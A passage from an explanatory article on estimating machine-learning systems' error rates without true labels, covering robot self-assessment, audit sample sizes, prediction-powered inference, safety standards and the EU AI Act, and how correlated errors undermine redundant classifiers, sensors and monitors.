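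Assumption checks failed in two cases. In one, the researchers damaged a simulated robot's wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The software detected the violated assumptions but kept predicting success for some time, because no training run had included such severe damage. In the other, a person moved each block just as the robot arm reached for it. The check for moving objects didn't work properly, and the software predicted success when it used only the assumption checks. The progress checks predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds, so it helps to use both kinds of check.

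The method also takes a lot of work to build. The navigation software took about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment took more than 2,700. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related framework that separately scores several aspects of a robot's competence, including the quality of its planner and world model, and its past experience.

#### Checking the self-assessment

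A robot's prediction of success can be wrong, so Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second model that estimates whether the prediction is correct. It uses four inputs: how closely the present situation resembles earlier runs, how confident the original prediction is, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is done. The first might have given a warning about the damaged wheel.

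The table compares the original assessment with two alternatives. Ranking ability is the probability that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Navigation: ranking ability | Navigation: calibration error | Robot arm: ranking ability | Robot arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
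| Original, rescaled to match known outcomes | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second-level model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the second-level model greatly improves ranking ability, but its score isn't directly comparable with the original assessment's. The original score treats a robot's success as the positive case, whereas the second-level score treats a correct prediction as the positive case. A high second-level score is useful for deciding when to ignore the robot's prediction. For calibration alone, simple rescaling did about as well as the second-level model.

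The second-level model also needs its own labelled runs. When the researchers used those extra runs for the original navigation assessment instead, its ranking ability rose to 0.985. The second-level model would also need a monitor, as would each monitor added after it.

### How much an audit can establish

In an audit, people find the true labels for a random sample of items, which gives a direct estimate of the system's error rate as far as those labels are correct. If the error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of $n$ items is $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of 1% and 300 items, that is 4.9%, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 items can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

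One error in 300 items raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need about 470 items in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 items with no errors.

An audit's result applies only to the items from which the auditors drew the sample. At ten labels a day, auditors need a month to label 300 items, and the system may have changed by then. A label-free alarm can monitor the system between audits, and auditors can check whether an alarm was real. But if they label only the items that set off the alarm, they will learn nothing about the errors it misses.

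### Using an audit to correct a label-free estimate

Prediction-powered inference combines a small audit with a large number of automatic judgments. An automatic judge, such as a language model, first marks a large batch of answers as right or wrong. People then check a random sample, and the judge's average mistake on that sample becomes a correction for the whole batch:

$$\hat{e} = g_{\text{batch}} + (e_{\text{audit}} - g_{\text{audit}}).$$

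Here $g$ is the share of answers that the judge marks wrong, and $e$ is the share that are really wrong.

Suppose the judge marks 6% of 10,000 answers as wrong. In an audit of 200 other answers, people find 18 errors, or 9%. The judge marked 10 of those 200 answers as wrong, or 5%, catching nine of the real errors and flagging one right answer. It understated the error rate in the audit by 4 points, so adding 4 points to its 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10% for the batch, with a margin of about 3.1 points either way. The audit alone would give 9%, with a margin of about 4 points.

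The correction works even if the judge is biased, as long as the audited answers are a random sample of the same stream. The judge's quality affects only the margin. With a very poor judge, the formula can be less precise than the audit alone. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply both of the judge's figures by an adjustable weight. If the weight is zero, the estimate uses only the audit. They choose the weight for each round from earlier data, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

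They combine these estimates into an alarm with an anytime-valid limit on false alarms. Unlike Amoukou and colleagues' alarm, it needs some labels in every round but doesn't assume anything about how the judge or the second model behaves on new data. Zhang and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to check, and report that their alarm detects harmful changes sooner than monitors that use only labels and monitors that use no labels. But it uses the average error since the start, so it too will react slowly after a long period of good performance.

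Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed, whatever method is used to correct the judge's bias.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The most useful judge with that accuracy marks all ten wrong answers as wrong, along with ten right ones, so only half of the 20 answers it marks wrong are actually wrong. Even with an unlimited supply of unlabelled answers, the engineer would need about 56% as many labels as without the judge. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better model to judge them.

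#### Several classifiers and twenty labels

An engineer can reduce labelling much further if several classifiers answer the same items and the engineer is willing to rely on a statistical model of their scores. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) calls this method semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME). SSME treats the classifiers' confidence scores as a mixture of groups, one for each true label. The few labelled items show which group goes with which label, and the unlabelled items help to determine the groups' shapes. SSME then estimates the probability of each label for each unlabelled item and calculates the classifiers' accuracy from those probabilities.

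If a classifier is 85% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 20 labelled items has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. When SSME used 1,000 unlabelled items as well as 20 labelled ones, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points across five binary classification tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. The closest competing method was off by 3.4 points. Averaged over accuracy and three other performance measures, SSME's errors were about a fifth as large as those from using the labelled items alone.

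SSME's advantage shrinks with more labels. It reduced the error in estimated accuracy by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. The advantage was also smaller for classifiers built on language models, where the average factor was 2.3.

These savings don't contradict Dorner and colleagues' limit, which concerns methods that remove a judge's bias whatever form it takes, whereas SSME can be biased if its model of the scores is wrong. In the earlier example, where a trap misled every classifier on 5% of items, a sample of 20 would contain one trapped item on average and none about 36% of the time. That is probably too little evidence to outweigh 1,000 unlabelled items on which the classifiers confidently agree. Shanmugam and colleagues also drew their labelled and unlabelled items from the same source, and they leave changing conditions to future work. An engineer therefore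 can't safely combine last year's 20 labels with this month's data.

#### Finding where the errors are

A few new labels can also help locate errors. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a small labelled sample from the new setting to train an "audit model", which predicts where the old classifier is likely to fail. They use the rest to decide how many plausible labels to list for each item, so that the lists include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time on average. Items on which the old classifier seems unreliable get longer lists.

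In their example, a classifier has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. Lists that are always right for the first group and always wrong for the second still meet a 90% target on average. The audit model, which is meant to prevent this, needs no assumption about how the data have changed, but it must have enough labels from the weak spots to find them.

### What standards and laws require

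*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports the views of two members of a US National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, but safety engineers want error rates of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, no realistic audit could establish such a rate. Jonathan How, another member, acknowledged a lot of progress but called existing guidance inadequate for what is to come.

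The main standards for vehicles and other autonomous machines address the developer's reasoning and processes and don't list approved estimators. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and calls for indicators that can show whether the argument still holds once the product is in use. A developer could include a label-free estimate in such an argument, but would have to justify its assumptions. None of the three standards makes such an estimate sufficient evidence of an error rate.

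The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level in the instructions for use. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act doesn't say these data must include true labels, so a provider's plan could include label-free monitoring, but the Act doesn't endorse it as a way to measure accuracy. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

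*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed continuing to evaluate medical devices after they are in use, and it presents its five-model monitor as a way to do this for commercial programs. Hospitals that monitor such programs now mostly compare past outputs with radiologists' labels, usually for a small share of the scans. The FDA's guidance consists of recommendations, and clearing a program for sale doesn't mean the agency accepts another program's estimate of the cleared program's error rate. A manufacturer that wants to rely on such a monitor would still need labelled scans to show how many errors the monitor misses.

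## The case for using these estimates in safety engineering

A label-free estimate can't satisfy any of these standards by itself, but it might still serve a more modest purpose. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues argue that although the self-assessment problem has no general solution, "in the right engineering context these solutions are practical and useful". We can reconstruct their argument as four premises:

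1. Engineers have to watch some deployed systems whose true labels arrive late or never.
2. In some of these systems, design or physics makes a useful assumption nearly true, for example that errors are independent or that prevalence is stable.
3. When the assumption is false, the estimates often come out impossible, which warns the engineer.
4. A warning that is sometimes wrong is still worth having if the response to it is safe.

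If all four are true, the methods are useful in those systems, even though they fail in others.

The mammograms and advertising identities described earlier establish the first premise, but late labels make a much stronger case for using these estimates than missing labels do. A hospital that estimates an error rate can compare it with confirmed diagnoses a year later and learn how far off its estimates tend to be. Nobody can make that comparison for the advertising systems, so a false assumption about them could go unnoticed for years.

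### Reasons to expect independent errors

Independence is most plausible when components fail for physical reasons. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accept it for computers in separate chassis with their own power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding, but not for design faults. A trained model's mistakes are more like design faults, because they are present from the start and appear whenever an input triggers them.

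A car's sensors may fail independently under one kind of fault but not under another, so an engineer has to consider each kind separately. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), direct sunlight can blind a car's camera while its radar keeps measuring distances. But a software delay or a frozen frame can corrupt the data before the car combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally.

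The assumption that prevalence is stable is sometimes easier to justify, and for rare labels it narrows the possible error rate considerably. Suppose a factory knows that about 100 of every 10,000 parts are cracked, and a classifier marks 300 as cracked. It has made 200 errors if it found every cracked part and 400 if it found none, so its error rate is between 2% and 4%. But the assumption fails if a bad batch of metal raises the number of cracked parts to 500, which is also when inspection matters most. If the classifier still marks 300 parts, it could be making up to 800 errors.

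### False assumptions that look fine

The third premise is the weakest. Consider three classifiers that are each 90% accurate on both labels, with the labels equally common. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two classifiers' errors. The covariance of their votes is then $0.16 + 0.09\rho$. The three-classifier formula attributes all of it to the true labels, and gives an error rate of

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{0.64 + 0.36\rho}}{2}.$$

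| Correlation between errors | Estimated error rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 8.9% |
| 0.3 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0% |

Positive correlation between the classifiers' errors, however strong, never gives this estimate an impossible value. Even three identical classifiers would only appear to be perfect. Impossible values are more likely when classifiers differ in accuracy or share errors unevenly, but similar classifiers are the most likely to share errors.

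"Often" in the premise should therefore be "sometimes". Corrada-Emmanuel himself wrote in 2023 that the algebra can't resolve the problem of monitoring the monitors, "only ameliorate it", and recommended combining it with methods that use more information about the application. The argument can still hold with the weaker premise, but it then depends mostly on the engineer's reasons for expecting independence.

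### How far the comparison with error-correcting codes goes

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct some of the errors caused by noise. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare choosing between the two solutions for three classifiers to a decoder's choice between one flipped bit and seven. The comparison is reasonable for that choice. If noise flips each bit of an eight-bit word 1% of the time, independently, one particular flip is $99^6$, or almost a trillion, times as likely as flips in the other seven bits. The odds for classifiers are less extreme, since a broken data pipeline could make all three fail at once. But if that happens on one day in 1,000, the assumption that they work is still correct on the other 999.

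The comparison is a much weaker defence of the independence assumption. In one simple code, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. If noise flips 1% of the transmitted bits independently, the result is wrong for about 3 bits in 10,000. If interference also flips all three copies of one bit in every 1,000, the error rate rises to about 13 in 10,000.

Communications engineers can deal with correlated errors because they can measure them. They send a message that the receiver already knows, which serves as ground truth, then count the flipped bits and check whether the errors come in bursts. They design the code for the noise rate they measured, and if the errors do come in bursts, they can send the three copies of a message at different times so that one burst is unlikely to hit them all. An engineer with three classifiers and no labels doesn't know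 the rate of shared errors. The nearest equivalent is to measure how often the classifiers' errors coincide on old labelled data and assume that the rate hasn't changed.

### Cheap sensors checking a precise one

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose comparing a self-driving car's sensors with each other as an extra layer of protection. A car can already detect some failures, such as a sensor losing power, but they suggest the comparison might reveal problems earlier. They would also use quick, rough depth maps to check a slower, more precise one.

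The three-sensor formula can reveal that a precise sensor has deteriorated much sooner than it can confirm that the sensor is still precise. Suppose a precise range finder has a typical error of 10 centimetres, two cheap ones have typical errors of 1 metre, and all three take ten readings a second with unrelated errors. If the precise one's typical error grows to 1 metre, the formula shows this clearly within about ten seconds. If its typical error is still 10 centimetres, its error variance is 0.01 square metres, but even after 10,000 readings, or 17 minutes, the estimate of that variance has a standard error of about the same size.

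With ten cheap sensors, about 260 readings give the same precision. But if rain causes a 1% correlation between the errors of every pair of cheap sensors, the estimated variance of the precise sensor doubles, and adding sensors or readings will not correct this. The arrangement is good at catching gross faults but poor at showing that a precise instrument is still precise.

It also can't check individual readings, because a single 50-centimetre mistake by the precise sensor is indistinguishable from the noise of the cheap ones. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Cheap sensors don't meet that standard, so a car that must reject single bad readings needs a different checker.

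### Detecting a fault, ranking components, certifying a rate

The effect of shared errors depends on how the engineer uses the estimate. The table continues the example of three classifiers with equally common labels.

| Situation | True error rates of 1, 2 and 3 | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has an error correlation of 0.3 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 6.8%, 6.8%, 6.8% |
| Classifier 1 then deteriorates on its own | 20%, 10%, 10% | 16.0%, 6.8%, 6.8% |
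| Only classifiers 1 and 2 share errors (correlation 0.3) | 10%, 10%, 8% | 6.8%, 6.8%, 11.2% |

Detecting a fault is the easiest of these uses. When classifier 1's true error rate rises by 10 points, its estimated rate rises by 9, although every estimate is still too low. Detection requires the shared errors to stay roughly constant, which is a weaker condition than independence. It fails if the new fault misleads all the classifiers in the same way, as in the earlier trap example.

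Ranking the classifiers by these estimates works only if they share errors about equally. In the last row of the table they don't, so the best classifier appears to be the worst. An engineer who replaced it would remove the only classifier whose errors were independent of the others'.

Certifying a low error rate is the hardest use of these estimates, because even a few errors shared by all the classifiers can be a large part of the total. Suppose the target is one error in 10,000, and three classifiers each make 100 errors in a million items. All three get the same 50 items wrong, and each classifier's other 50 errors are on items the other two get right. Only the separate errors produce disagreements, 150 in all, so the estimated error rate is about one in 20,000, half the true rate. If half their errors were shared in this way, classifiers with twice the permitted error rate could appear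 to meet the target.

If each classifier were wrong on 10% of items, the same 50 shared errors would be a tiny fraction of its roughly 100,000 errors and would hardly affect the estimate. At an error rate of one in 10,000, they are half of each classifier's errors, and they are among 999,850 unanimous answers. An auditor would have to check about 60,000 of those answers to have a 95% chance of finding even one shared error.

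The mistake is worse if the engineer combines the three classifiers by majority vote. If their errors were independent and occurred at the estimated rate, the vote would be wrong about 7.5 times in a billion. The vote's actual error rate is at least 50 in a million, more than 6,000 times higher.

### Why testing can't fill the gap

Butler and Finelli made the same point about redundant programs. In one of their examples, three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and the system runs them every second and takes a vote. If failures are independent, the chance of a wrong vote in any hour is about one in 100 million. If not, it could be as high as 0.5%. (They give about 1%, but that is the chance that any version fails, and a wrong vote takes two.)

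Testing doesn't easily distinguish independent failures from correlated ones. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would expect about three system failures in 100 million hours, but the true rate is over 300 times higher. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, often enough for coincident failures to show up in a million tests. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove a model of shared failures but can never prove one for extremely reliable software.

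Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much an engineer can learn from a system that has never failed. An engineer who starts with no other knowledge and sees the system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To expect even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the engineer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without one.

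If a company's development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that it will succeed in the next. That is encouraging, but far below the confidence that a flight-control system needs.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the basic message of their earlier work was still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what an engineer can justifiably claim, which depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important to know whether the program that marks each test result as right or wrong can be trusted. Estimating an AI system's error rate without labels raises the same problem from the start, because there are no known correct answers to check its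 outputs against.

A developer might try to avoid the long tests by dividing a safety target between redundant parts. For example, if two driving systems must not both fail more than once in 100 million hours, the developer might test each for no more than one failure in 10,000 hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers this kind of approach workable for some designs, but only with a documented analysis of whether the parts are independent, or a statistical model that allows for their dependence.

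### Wrong alarms and false reassurance

The value of a fallible alarm depends on how much harm is done by responding to it. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitor detects half of all faults but gives a false alarm on 2% of days. That is about 40 false alarms for each fault detected, so the monitor is worthwhile if responding to an alarm does less than about a fortieth of the harm of a missed fault. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a failed train coming to a halt, which is usually a safe response. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe response.

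The fourth premise is therefore true of many systems, but it covers only alarms. People also react to the absence of alarms, which can falsely reassure them. Suppose regular audits catch 80% of faults, and a new monitor independently catches half of the faults that the audits miss. Together they catch 90%. If managers then save money by cutting the audits until they catch only 40%, the total falls to 70%, which is less than the audits caught before the monitor was installed.

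Supporters can reply that the monitor was meant only to supplement other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence, so that others still work if one fails. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective alone. The reply is sound as long as the other layers stay in place and don't share the monitor's weaknesses.

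Shared weaknesses can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes ten hypothetical safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if a single weakness defeats all of them in one case in 1,000, the true rate is at least ten million times higher. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a less extreme example, based on a measured correlation between errors in an AI agent's work. With that correlation, two components that each fail 5% of the time are 6.7 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. The chance that at least one of them fails drops slightly, from 9.8% to 8.3%. The correlation therefore helps when a task needs every step to succeed,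 but hurts when one component is supposed to back up another.

#### Putting an estimate into an assurance case

Recent work on assurance cases, which include the safety cases described earlier, suggests how an engineer could use a label-free estimate without overstating what it shows. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks developers to state which assumptions their evidence shares, and warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure. Three classifiers that agree should not count as three separate pieces of evidence unless someone can explain why their errors would differ.

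*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method based on "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the evidence. The developer has to refute each one, reduce its importance or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The paper's example is a claim that monitoring will detect all new kinds of cyberattack within a day. For a label-free estimate, the obvious defeater is an error that every component makes. It is probably enough to reject a claim that the system's error rate is below one in 10,000. But if the claim is only that the monitor will notice when a single sensor fails, a developer could answer the defeater by disturbing each sensor in turn and recording what happens.

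Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, says that writing out a formal argument can expose an outlandish claim and lead to a similar, usually more modest claim that evidence might support. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how confident anyone can be about its probability of failure. A label-free estimate would provide a number, but the engineer would still have to justify its assumptions before treating it as a probability of failure.

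### A checklist and two examples

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts with the questions of what the system is and how good it has to be. An engineer considering a label-free estimate could start with the same questions, then ask why the errors should be independent and what would reveal shared errors.

In the favourable example below, a trained model reads the water level in a tank from a camera image, and a pressure gauge and a float also measure it. In the unfavourable example, similar AI models write, defend and test a software company's programs, an arrangement that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about.

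| Question | Water tank | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| What will the estimate decide? | Whether to stop the pump and inspect a sensor | Whether to release a change without human review |
| How good must the system be? | Typical errors must stay well below 5 cm | At most one serious flaw in 10,000 changes |
| When does the truth arrive? | Every month, from a measuring stick | When somebody finds the flaw, if ever |
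| Why would errors be independent? | Glare affects only the camera, and sediment only the gauge | There is no good reason, because the models have similar training |
| What could mislead every part? | A frozen data logger | A kind of flaw that none of the models recognises |
| Is the response to an alarm safe? | Yes, the tank holds several hours' supply | Yes, but a shared blind spot causes no alarm |
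| What else would catch a shared error? | The measuring stick, and a separate check on the logger | Outside experts reviewing a random sample |

Suppose the float has a typical error of 2 centimetres, and the gauge and the camera model each have a typical error of 1 centimetre. If glare raises the model's error to 5 centimetres, the mean squared differences are 29 between the model and the float, 26 between the model and the gauge, and 5 between the float and the gauge. The three-sensor formula then gives the model an error variance of (29 + 26 − 5)/2 = 25, which matches its typical error of 5 centimetres. If the float's and gauge's errors were not independent but had a correlation of 0.3, the estimate would be 5.1 centimetres, and the engineer would make the same decision. The monthly measurement would eventually reveal an error common to all three instruments.

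The software company can't rely on its estimate in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes flaws that one model introduces, another misses and a third never tests for. Such flaws produce no disagreements to count. Outside experts would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen changes without finding any of these flaws to show that they affect fewer than one change in 10,000. The company can still use disagreements between its models to decide which changes a person should review first. For flaws that produce no disagreement, it would do better to limit the damage, for example by keeping the new software away from customers' payment details.
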